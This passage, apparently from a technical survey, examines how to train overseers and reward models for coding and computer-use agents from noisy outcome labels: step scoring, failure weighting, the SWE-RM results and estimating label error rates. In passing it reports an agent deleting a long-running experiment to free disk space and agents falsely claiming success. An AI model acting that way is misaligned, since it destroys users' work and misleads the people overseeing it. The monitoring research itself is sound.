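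These methods are harder to apply to agents than to mathematics. A model can continue a mathematics solution from its text alone, but continuing an agent's run from a given step requires a copy of its files and programs as they were at that step. Sampling eight continuations from each step of a 28-step run also requires 224 partial runs.

Agents also often recover from mistakes. If every first mistake in TRAVERSE had its domain's average chance of recovery, at least one of eight continuations would succeed after 81% of the terminal mistakes and nearly all of the software mistakes. The true shares would be lower because some mistakes can't be repaired, but the yes-or-no rule would still accept many faulty steps. The check for explicit corrections should help, except when an agent repairs a mistake without mentioning it.

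### Treating the run as a bag of steps

In *multiple-instance learning*, labels belong to groups of examples, called bags. A pathologist might label a whole tissue image "tumour" without marking where the tumour is, and a model has to learn which patches contain it. Jia and colleagues apply this to mathematics. Each solution is a bag, and the examples in it are the solution up to step 1, the solution up to step 2 and so on. They assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong.

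The overseer gives each beginning of a solution a probability p_t of containing an error. Jia and colleagues tried using the largest p_t as the probability for the whole solution and comparing it with the outcome label. The overseer's scores stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The last beginning is the complete solution, so the overseer could predict the outcome from that alone, and the training did not require it to score the earlier ones correctly.

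They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that gives suspicious beginnings more weight:

P(solution is wrong) = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^{p_t/α} / Σ e^{p_j/α}.

This is close to the maximum when α is small and close to a plain average when α is large. For example, suppose two overseers judge a wrong four-step solution whose mistake is at step 3. One flags the mistake when it occurs, and the other waits until the end.

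| Scores for the four beginnings | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

The right answer is 1. The maximum does not distinguish between the two overseers, but with α = 1 the one that waits has nearly twice the cross-entropy loss (0.86 compared with 0.44). But a large α also rewards the overseer for raising the scores of sound early steps in wrong solutions. Correct solutions limit this effect because they contain similar early steps. Jia and colleagues prove that the true labels minimise the expected loss if α is small enough and no group of sound beginnings appears too much more often in wrong solutions than in correct ones.

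A 7-billion-parameter overseer trained with only final answers as labels reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The next best method in their comparison, which also needs continuations, reached 38.1. In a separate test, they used human annotations to label whether each solution contained an error, so their assumption held exactly. A 4-billion-parameter overseer then scored 64.3, close to the score of one trained on every step label. The base model and the solutions also changed, so cleaner labels may explain only part of the increase from 40.2 to 64.3.

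The assumption fails when an agent makes a mistake, repairs it and solves the task. The outcome label then trains the overseer to score every step as sound, including the mistake. Jia and colleagues tested something similar by replacing 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", and F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. In TRAVERSE, however, 30% of the solved runs contained a mistake, and 43% of the failed runs had no single mistake for the overseer to find, a kind of label error that Jia and colleagues did not test. Solved and failed software runs contain mistakes almost equally often, so the method would have very little to learn from them.

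The same assumption affects how developers combine step scores. Jia and colleagues multiply them to rank whole solutions, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low rank. That suits a proof, but it would penalise a coding agent that broke something and then fixed it.

They suggest an extension for reasoning that backtracks, in which the overseer judges only the conclusions the model has not withdrawn. For an agent, this would mean judging the current state of the files instead of their history. This could work for an edit that the agent reverts, but not for a deleted database, because the agent cannot undo the deletion.

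### What outcomes alone can reveal about a step

Better methods can only use the information that outcomes contain, and Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a limit on how much that is. Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain step is sound or faulty, and everything that follows works the same way in both cases. Just after the step, the two cases differ by an amount Δ², a standard statistical measure of how easy they are to tell apart. Each later step blurs the difference, so that at most a share η of it survives. With d steps left before the outcome, telling the two cases apart with a total error of at most ε takes at least

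n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^d Δ²)

independent runs. The number grows exponentially with d. For Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the minimum is:

| Steps before the outcome | η = 0.9 | η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 runs | 287 runs |
| 30 | 191 runs | about 360,000 runs |
| 100 | about 305,000 runs | about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ runs |

With a million outcomes, we can learn something about steps up to about 110 steps from the end if η is 0.9, but only up to 32 if η is 0.7.

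A simple model shows where η comes from. Suppose a run is either on track or off track, and each step switches it from one to the other with probability p. Then η = (1 − 2p)², which is 0.81 for p = 5% and 0 for p = 50%. Recoveries and new mistakes both make the outcome depend less on what happened earlier. If a mistake can't be undone and nothing else goes wrong, its effect lasts until the end of the run and is easy to detect from outcomes. Outcomes are therefore most informative about mistakes that can't be undone and least informative about those that agents usually repair.

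Sampling several continuations from the same point helps only a little. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the formula that Kohli applied to judges implies that eight continuations provide as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, and that no number of continuations can provide more evidence than five independent ones. Even five times as much evidence extends the reach by only 15 steps if η is 0.9, or by 4.5 steps if η is 0.7.

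The bound is less discouraging for a real overseer than the table suggests. It applies to evidence about one step at one distance from the end of a run, but an overseer can learn from runs where a harmful kind of edit happened late, then recognise that kind of edit early in other runs. Pretraining also gives an overseer a good deal of information about code before it is trained on any outcomes. Emadi contrasts the result with a 2025 theorem by a different Jia and colleagues, in which learning from outcomes needs only moderately more data than learning from step labels. That theorem requires the recorded runs to cover the relevant situations well, which in Emadi's model becomes exponentially harder as runs get longer.

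Checks partway through a run shorten the distance from each step to the next known result. If every step weakens the signal equally, evenly spaced checks work best. Otherwise, checks should be closest together where the signal weakens fastest. With η = 0.7 and a million runs, a 100-step task needs at least three checks, so that no step is more than 25 steps from the next check or the final outcome. For a coding agent, a check could be a test of one component or a person's review of the current files.

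Such checks help with mistakes that affect the task. The agent that deleted a long-running experiment to free disk space would have passed them, because its project built correctly with or without the experiment. To learn that this step was wrong, an overseer needs labels based on the step itself.

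## How much failed episodes should count

Failed runs are plentiful, but their labels are doubtful wherever a test may have rejected a correct fix. Developers therefore have to decide how much failures should influence training. They use five kinds of rule, and each relies on an assumption about the labels:

| Treatment of failures | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Drop them | Failed runs contain little worth learning |
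| Sample them at a fixed ratio to successes | The share of successes in the data doesn't matter, or someone can correct for it later |
| Multiply their loss by a constant | Failure labels are equally reliable on every task |
| Weight them by partial success or length | These measures track correctness |
| Mask the steps judged harmful | The judge can find those steps |

Developers can drop every failed episode when training agents, which learn by imitation, but not when training overseers, because an overseer that saw only YES labels would learn to answer YES to everything. In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained computer-use agents only on successful runs, although they knew this discarded good work. They compared 100 failed runs with successful ones by hand and found that 78 shared a sequence of steps with a successful run.

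Developers training overseers usually fix the ratio of successes to failures. Pan and colleagues used equal numbers of each, as did *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026). *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to four failures per success. It cites SWE-RM for this recipe, although SWE-RM used two successes per failure. Constant weights are more common in agent training. For example, *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put a weight of 0.2 on the part of the loss that steers an agent away from actions judged to cause failure.

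### What a constant weight does to the scores

Take a group of runs that look alike to the overseer, and suppose for now that all labels are right. A share p of the runs is correct. If each failure has weight w and the overseer scores the group at q, the average cross-entropy is

−p log q − w(1 − p) log(1 − q).

The successes pull the score up with strength p/q, and the failures pull it down with strength w(1 − p)/(1 − q). The loss is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

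q = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

With w = 0.5, a run whose true chance is 0.40 gets 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57.

| True chance, p | w = 2 | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Each column rises from top to bottom, so the ranking is the same for every weight, but only w = 1 gives calibrated scores. At w = 0.5, a developer who accepts runs scoring above 0.5 accepts every run with a true chance above one third.

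Keeping each failure with probability w and discarding the rest has the same ideal effect. *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) derives the formula for that case and its inverse, p = wq/(wq + 1 − q). A developer who knows w can use the inverse to restore the scores. A developer could instead fit a second model to correct them, but this takes additional data in the original proportions (*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, 2024).

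In practice, weighting examples and discarding them can give different results. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), loss weights changed a network's decisions early in training, but the effect faded over many passes through the data. A network that already fits every label has almost no loss left to weight. Discarding examples had a lasting effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of weighting faded on images, except when training penalised large parameters.

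Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar difference in tree-based models on five datasets. Discarding examples until the classes were equal raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.186, while AUC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. Weighting the classes equally raised the calibration error only to 0.058. Liu concludes that changing the data harms calibration but rebalancing the loss does not. It's also possible that the trees fitted their training labels so closely that the weights had little effect.

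### Why a weight does not undo false negatives

A developer may give failures less weight because some of them are really correct runs. Suppose 20% of correct runs carry the label "wrong" and there are no false positives. The chance of a positive label is then 0.8p, and the weight that restores a score of p is

w = 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p).

This weight is 0.78 for a run with p = 0.1, 0.67 for p = 0.5 and 0.29 for p = 0.9, so no constant weight corrects every score. A constant of 0.67 does put the 0.5 threshold back in the right place, which is all that Natarajan and colleagues' reweighting is designed to do. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) instead gives each example its own weight, but this requires estimating how likely that example was to get its label.

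Giving failures a constant weight corrects exactly for successes that are missing from the data at random, but only partly for successes mislabelled as failures. If 20% of the correct runs were missing, a weight of 0.8 on failures would restore the original proportions. A mislabelled success is also counted as a failure, and the weight doesn't correct for that. These false failures hardly matter when success is rare, because genuine failures far outnumber them. If 20% of successes are mislabelled and w = 0.8, a run with p = 0.1 gets an estimate of 0.098, which is nearly right, but a run that is certain to be correct gets only 0.83.

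Giving failed episodes less weight does not help when the overseer can recognise a group in which every correct run is wrongly labelled a failure, such as the fixes without the unstated wording. The group has no positive labels, so the score that fits it best is 0 at any weight above zero.

### Weights that depend on the run or the task

If the weight varies between runs, the order of the scores can change. Suppose a developer halves the weight of long failures, reasoning that a long run probably completed most of the task. A short run with p = 0.6 still scores 0.60, but a long run with p = 0.5 now scores 0.67. Best-of-N selection would choose the long run, even though it is less likely to be correct.

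A weight that depends only on the task keeps the order of runs within each task but removes information about difficulty. For the first stage of training, Hu and Chong took one success and one failure from every task that had both. An overseer trained on such pairs would give a typical run a score of 0.5 whether agents solve its task 10% or 90% of the time. In effect, it learns whether a run is better than usual for its task. Such a score suits best-of-N selection, where all candidates attempt the same task, but a monitor would need the task's failure rate to interpret it.

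Partial credit changes what the overseer learns to predict. Suppose one kind of run passes all the tests 60% of the time and none otherwise, while another passes all of them 10% of the time and three quarters of them otherwise. If the label is the share of tests passed, the first kind averages 0.60 and the second averages 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.78. The overseer then learns to score the second kind higher, although it fails some tests 90% of the time.

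Partial credit is easier to defend as a temporary aid for training an agent. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent had to repair annotations so that a program could prove some code correct. At first, 3.1% of its attempts on held-out tasks succeeded, and nearly all of its reward came from proving some of the required conditions. By the end of training, 68.8% succeeded. The researchers measured progress by complete proofs, so they would have noticed if the agent had only been collecting partial credit.

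How developers count partial successes can matter more than the weight they give to failures. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a collection of conversations between users and coding agents. Of these, 32.6% ended in full success, 57.8% in partial success and 8.6% in failure, and users abandoned the other 1.0%. The success rate is 33% if partial successes count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. By comparison, only about 0.8% of users' negative ratings in the dataset are flagged as unfair to the agent.

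### The SWE-RM experiments

Shum and colleagues tested several ratios. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and two Qwen agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, attempt tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. The agents produced more than 400,000 runs, about 100,000 of which were usable.

The labels came from the fail-to-pass tests. The paper doesn't mention pass-to-pass tests, so a run that fixed the issue but broke something else may have counted as a success. The team dropped every task that no run had solved, because it expected those tasks to have unfair tests or vague descriptions. Zhang and colleagues' later audit of SWE-Gym supports that choice.

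The ratio experiment varied the mix of training runs but kept their total number fixed. The evaluation used scores for 32 runs on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Calibration error is again the average gap between scores and success rates, and the best-of-32 results are percentages of tasks solved.

| Successes : failures | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32, Flash | Best-of-32, Max |
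|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8 | 70.2 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0 | 69.4 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6 | 71.8 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2 | 70.6 |

The 2:1 mix had the best AUC and calibration for both agents, and Shum and colleagues adopted it. They could not test higher ratios because they had too few successes. The ratio mattered little for selection, where the best and worst mixes differed by nine tasks out of 500 for Flash and twelve for Max. The best mix for Max was 1:4.

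The algebra explains much of the change in calibration. Going from 2:1 to 1:8 multiplies the failures per success by sixteen, so a run that ideally scored 0.80 would now score 0.20. An overseer that learned only the 1:8 ratio would score every run 0.11. Flash succeeds on 51.6% of single runs and Max on 67.0%, so this overseer's scores would be too low by 0.41 and 0.56 on average. The measured errors, 0.349 and 0.541, are not far below that. By the same algebra, however, the error should be larger at 1:4 than at 1:2, and it was smaller for both agents.

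The amount of data had a larger effect than the ratio. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong run with a mistakenly high score. With more than 20,000 examples, selection generally improved as the number of candidates grew. Increasing the number of examples from 25,000 to 100,000 improved selection only a little but continued to improve calibration. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

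Shum and colleagues also retested the verifier that Pan and colleagues had trained on 2,636 runs. On Flash's runs, its AUC was 0.776, almost the same as the final SWE-RM's 0.783. But when each verifier picked the best of 32 runs per task, the runs picked by Pan and colleagues' verifier solved 51.2% of tasks and those picked by SWE-RM solved 62.0%. A single run by Flash solved slightly more than 51.2%.

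### Why the measured ranking moved

AUC fell by 0.027 for Flash and 0.017 for Max when the ratio of successes to failures changed from 2:1 to 1:8. In theory, the ratio should not affect the ranking, but the theory assumes unlimited data and a random choice of failures. With a fixed total, the 1:8 mix contains a sixth as many successes as the 2:1 mix, so the overseer has fewer examples of correct work to learn from.

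Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked out how limited data can change the ranking. Discarding failures makes the estimates noisier, but it also widens the gaps between runs with low chances of success and narrows the gaps between runs with high ones. If the model keeps a share β of the failures, the ranking improves where

β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(variance after discarding / variance before).

The left side is the factor that multiplies a small difference in p. At β = 0.5, it falls from 2 for runs almost certain to fail to 0.5 for runs almost certain to succeed. In a simulation where 25% of cases were positive, balancing the classes raised the rank correlation with the true probabilities from 0.59 to 0.79 on the two thirds of cases that met the condition, and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.87 on the rest.

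By this reasoning, discarding failures does the most harm among the strongest candidates, the ones best-of-N selection has to compare. But the derivation assumes the estimated probability is equally noisy for all runs. An overseer like SWE-RM computes its score from the difference between two log probabilities, and a weight only adds a constant to that difference. The effect may therefore be much weaker for such overseers.

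The ratio of successes to failures also affects what share of the labels are false negatives. If 7% of failure labels are false, roughly the minimum from Zhang and colleagues' audit, that share is about 2% at 2:1 and 6% at 1:8. If these errors are systematic, they can change the ranking. Some of the change in AUC may also be chance, since Shum and colleagues give a single result per ratio and AUC does not fall steadily as failures increase.

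Training an overseer on equal numbers of successes and failures does not guarantee that it will recognise both equally well. Hu and Chong trained a 30-billion-parameter overseer on balanced data and tested it on 43,445 runs, about two thirds of them successful. Before training, the model recognised only 51 of the 14,704 failures. After training, it accepted 85% of the successes but also 36% of the failures. Hu and Chong suggest that failures are more varied and have subtler signs, and they plan to try other ratios. Alternatively, some of the accepted failures may have been correct runs that failed an unfair test.

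### Two overseers that differed in more than the ratio

Comparing the two overseers with nearly equal best-of-N gains doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because their training data also came from different sources. Shum and colleagues trained both on 20,000 runs. The overseer that supported stable reinforcement learning had a 2:1 ratio and learned from several agents and several task collections. The one that made training collapse had a 1:4 ratio and learned only from Claude's runs on SWE-rebench.

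The separate experiments suggest that the ratio was not the main cause of the 0.095 gap in AUC. Changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered AUC by about 0.015. Using only Claude's runs instead of a mixture lowered AUC by about 0.025, and using SWE-rebench alone gave the highest AUC of any combination of sources. Together, these effects account for less than half of the gap. The ratio may explain more of the difference in calibration, but no experiment changed the ratio alone and then ran reinforcement learning.

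When the reward combined the final SWE-RM's score with the test result, the trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward was the test result alone. The combined reward is 0.5 lower for an unfinished run than for a finished run that failed the tests and has the same SWE-RM score.

### Step Rejection Fine-Tuning

A failed run usually contains many sound steps, so one weight for the whole run is crude. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) weighted each step separately while training an agent to imitate a stronger one. They used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from the SWE-smith collection. Claude Sonnet 4 read the failed runs, without being told their outcome, and classified each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Harmful steps got weight 0 and all others weight 1. The agent still sees harmful steps in the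 history, so it can learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

The team measured each trained agent seven times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% |
| Failures | 27.7% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes | 30.9% |
| Successes, and failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

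Training on failed episodes alone raised the result by about 20 points. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, JetBrains Research's plain-language account of its own work, explains that the agent still learns how the stronger model reasons and uses its tools.

Adding masked failures to the successes raised the result by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). This gain is small, since changing only the random seed for training shifts the result by 1.1 points on average. The better evidence for masking comes from five training runs on failures alone, in which masking raised the result from 28.5% to 29.7%. The team did not try training on 10,000 successes, so it's unclear whether adding masked failures is better than adding more successes.

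The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 human-labelled steps, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not harmful. The result fell by 2.8 points when steps in successful runs were also masked. Perhaps a larger share of the critic's flags are wrong in successful runs.

Some masking rules need no critic. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses text patterns to find error messages and masks the agent responses that triggered them. It leaves a response unmasked if the error came from running tests or reproducing the bug, because such errors are a normal part of the work. The paper reports a gain of more than two points.

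Developers training an overseer should mask doubtful labels, not harmful steps. Harmful steps can safely be left out when training an agent, but an overseer needs them as examples of what to reject. A developer could label the steps that the critic calls harmful "wrong" and leave the other steps of a failed run blank. With this critic, about 40% of those "wrong" labels would be false. Labelling every step of a failed run "wrong" would be worse, since Slinko and colleagues' manual review of 20 failed runs found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. If an overseer gives one verdict per run, there are no step labels to mask, so the developer has to keep or drop the whole run.

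### When to discard a failure

Suppose that every run in some recognisable group is labelled "wrong", although a share r of them is correct. This could happen on tasks that no run has passed. If the developer keeps these runs, a well-trained overseer scores them at 0, and the squared gap between score and truth is r². If the developer drops them, the overseer has to judge such runs by what it learned elsewhere. If it then scores them at g on average, the squared gap is (g − r)². Dropping the runs is better when

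g < 2r.

When Zhang and colleagues retested flawed tasks without the disputed checks, about a fifth of the failed runs passed. Let r be the share of failed runs that are actually correct. With r = 0.2, dropping failed runs from the training data is better if the overseer would score them below 0.4 without training on them. With r = 0.05, dropping them is better only if that score would be below 0.1.

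The rule treats scores that are too high and too low as equally bad. For a monitor, approving a bad run usually does more harm than rejecting a good one, so its training data should keep more of the doubtful failures. The decision to drop a failure should also depend on whether similar ones remain in the data. Losing a few hundred ordinary wrong patches does little harm, but if a certain mistake occurs only on the hardest tasks, dropping those tasks removes every example of it.

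Zeng and colleagues discarded individual runs. They had GLM-5 examine the code and judge each patch, and kept a run only if that judgement matched the test result. This removes a correct patch that failed the tests whenever GLM-5 judges it correct. But it also removes accurately labelled failures that GLM-5 wrongly judged correct, and these hard cases are the most important ones for training an overseer. If GLM-5 rejects a correct patch for the same reason the tests did, the false label stays in the training data.

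## Estimating how good the labels are

Most remedies for bad labels require numbers that the labels alone don't provide. Loss corrections require a and b, and whether to drop runs labelled as failed depends on how many of them are actually correct. Developers can estimate these numbers by having someone check a sample of labels or by comparing several imperfect labellers. Checking takes more work per run but relies on fewer assumptions.

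### What 30 checked labels can show

When an expert re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs labeled "success", 8 of the labels turned out to be false. That is 27%, but a different 30 runs would probably have given a different figure. A 95% interval shows which true shares are compatible with the result. If a share f of n checked labels is false and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the interval is

[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

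For 8 false labels among 30 checked, the interval is (0.331 ± 0.171)/1.128, or 14% to 44%. If the expert had checked ten times as many labels and found 80 false among 300, the interval would be 22% to 32%, about a third as wide.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Rosset and colleagues drew their 30 runs from the successes that looked best, so the result may not hold for the other successes in the collection. The formula also assumes independent errors, so the interval is too narrow if many of the runs come from the same few tasks.

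### Why both kinds of label need checking

An audit of success labels can't find false negatives, because they all carry failure labels. It also can't be used to estimate the rate *a*, because *a* is a share of all wrong runs, and most wrong runs are labeled as failures, which the audit doesn't check.

Medical researchers call a related problem *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But these rates suggest about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with an abnormal scan and 50 among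 all 400 with a normal scan, so the scan catches only about 57%.

The same correction works for labels. A developer draws a random sample from each kind of label and scales the results up to the whole group. In the running example, with 100 checks of each kind, a typical result would be:

| | Labeled "correct" | Labeled "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 450 | 550 |
| Runs checked | 100 | 100 |
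| False labels found | 11 | 18 |
| Estimated false labels in the group | 49.5 | 99 |
| Estimated true labels in the group | 400.5 | 451 |

The wrong runs are the 49.5 false successes and the 451 true failures, so a is about 49.5/500.5 = 0.10. The correct runs are the 400.5 true successes and the 99 false failures, so b is about 99/499.5 = 0.20. The estimate of b is rough even with 100 checks, because the interval for 18 out of 100 is 12% to 27%, so b could be anywhere from 14% to 27%.

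Rare successes make b much harder to estimate. In the version of the example with only 50 correct runs out of 1,000, 865 runs are labeled "wrong" and 10 of those labels are false. A check of 100 of these runs will miss all 10 false labels about 29% of the time, and the developer will then estimate b as zero. Finding one false label gives an estimate of 18%, and finding two gives 30%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical studies. One study reported that a test caught 100% of cases, but a single missed case would have lowered this to 70%.

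### Using the rates on new data

Once we know a and b, we can also use them to correct the success rate. If a share s of the runs is labeled "correct", the true rate is (s − a)/J, which is (0.45 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.50 in the running example. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula still works when the new tasks are harder than the audited ones, provided a and b stay the same. The share of "correct" labels that are false does not carry over to harder tasks, because it rises as successes become rarer.

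To save effort, Lee and colleagues start with about ten checked examples of each true class, then put more of the remaining checks where they shorten the interval most. A developer who doesn't know the true classes in advance can divide the checks by label in the same way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², so the estimate becomes less certain as the labels get worse. The paper also warns that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them.

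Suppose a judge accepts 10% of agent A's failures but 25% of agent B's, and rejects 20% of both agents' successes. If A succeeds on 50% of tasks and B on 45%, the judge passes 45% of A's runs and about 50% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives estimated success rates of 50% for A and 57% for B, although B is the worse agent. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both error rates, or J, with an uncertainty interval, measured on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

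Some recent agent projects publish enough data to calculate the rates. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for building agent environments, compares two verifiers with human labels on 450 runs. The simpler verifier, a prompted model judge, agreed with the human labels on 72% of the runs. It accepted 83% of the successful runs, so b is 17%, but only 53% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. Together, these figures imply that about 31% of the runs succeeded and that a is about 33%. For the platform's own verifier, b is 5% and a is below 1%.

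Text patterns sorted the failed customer-service runs into false claims of success and honest admissions of failure. Advani manually checked 200 runs and confirmed 92% of the first label and 91% of the second. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels less often than the text patterns did. The two accuracy figures don't cover another 361 failed runs, about a fifth of the total, that the patterns left unclassified.

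Checking labels carefully takes a long time. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, required about 800 hours of three-way annotation, review of the annotations and a second check of the hard cases. It discarded runs with network failures or frozen programs before annotation, and later dropped some doubtful runs instead of forcing a label on them. These exclusions make the benchmark cleaner, but error rates measured on it may underestimate those in a developer's unfiltered data.

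### Estimating error rates without a trusted answer

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from the observers' answers alone, without knowing which answers are right. This can happen when several doctors take the same patient's history and record different answers. Applied to agent runs, the model has a hidden true outcome for each run, an overall success rate, and a separate a and b for each labeller. It assumes that the labellers' errors are independent given the true outcome.

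The difficulty is circular. Error rates would be easy to count if the true outcomes were known, and the outcomes would be easy to infer if the error rates were known. The method alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at each outcome, such as the majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to calculate the success rate and each labeller's a and b.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each run is correct.
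4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through step 3 for an item with two possible answers. In terms of agent runs, 20% of runs are correct, and three labellers have these rates:

| Labeller | Accepts correct runs | Accepts wrong runs | Verdict on this run |
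|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | correct |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | correct |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | wrong |

If the run is correct, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% success rate gives 0.00975. If the run is wrong, the corresponding figure is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the run is correct is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768) = 11%, although two of the three labellers accepted it. When the program returns to step 2, it counts this run as 0.11 of a correct run and 0.89 of a wrong one, so it adds 0.89 to labeller 1's count of false positives.

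Estimating error rates from yes-or-no labels alone requires at least three labellers. Two labellers can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the success rate and two error rates per labeller). Three labellers give seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two model labellers and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Without such outside information, many different error rates would have fitted its data equally well.

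Even with enough labellers, swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout fits the votes equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote, which fails if most labellers are usually wrong. Forcing every run into one of two classes also causes errors. According to *AGORA* (2026), when true quality varies continuously, part of the method's error remains however much data it has. Partly finished agent tasks are an example of quality varying in this way.

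### Heuristic rules as labellers

*Data Programming* (2016) extends the idea to labellers that are short programs rather than people or models. Each program, called a *labelling function*, contains one rule of thumb. For agent runs, one function might label a run "wrong" if the agent's last test command failed, another might label it "correct" if the user said thanks, and a third might label it "wrong" if the agent never edited a file. Functions may contradict each other, and each may abstain on runs where its rule doesn't apply.

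The program estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree with one another, then combines their votes into a probability for each run. The overseer trains on these probabilities. The training loss can give more weight to runs whose combined label is more certain (*The Word is Mightier than the Label*, 2021).

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a working system. Subject experts built models 2.8 times as fast by writing labelling functions as by labelling by hand, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than after seven hours of hand labelling. On six datasets, models trained this way came within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

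Weaver, a 2025 system, applies the method to model judges and reward models that score several candidate answers, and also removes the least informative of these models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that weighting the models by estimated accuracy improved selection by 17.1% over a plain average of their scores. Kohli found much smaller gains from weighting nine judges. Weights help when labellers differ widely in accuracy, but they can't correct an error that all the labellers make.

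Agent developers often have the several label sources these methods need. *Fara-7B* (2025), for example, filtered its training runs with three model judges. One reads the actions and the final response, one scores the run against a rubric, and one looks at the screenshots and the final response. The judges see different evidence, which makes their errors more likely to be independent. But at least two of them read the final response, so a persuasive false report could mislead both.

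### When two labellers share their errors

The estimates need no iteration in the simple case where half the runs are correct and each labeller is equally accurate on correct and wrong runs. If "correct" is coded as +1 and "wrong" as −1, the average product of labeller i's verdict and the truth is c_i = 2p_i − 1, where p_i is the labeller's accuracy. If labellers' errors are independent, the average product of two labellers' verdicts is c_i × c_j, and we can calculate this average from the verdicts alone.

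Suppose the averages are 0.48 for labellers 1 and 2, 0.40 for 1 and 3, and 0.30 for 2 and 3. Then

c₁² = (0.48 × 0.40)/0.30 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8 and the accuracy of labeller 1 is 90%. Dividing gives c₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.40/0.8 = 0.5, or accuracies of 80% and 75%.

Now let labellers 2 and 3 make some of the same mistakes. Their accuracies stay the same, but they are wrong together on 10% of runs instead of 5%, which raises their average product from 0.30 to 0.50. The formula now gives c₁² = 0.384:

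| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 82% |

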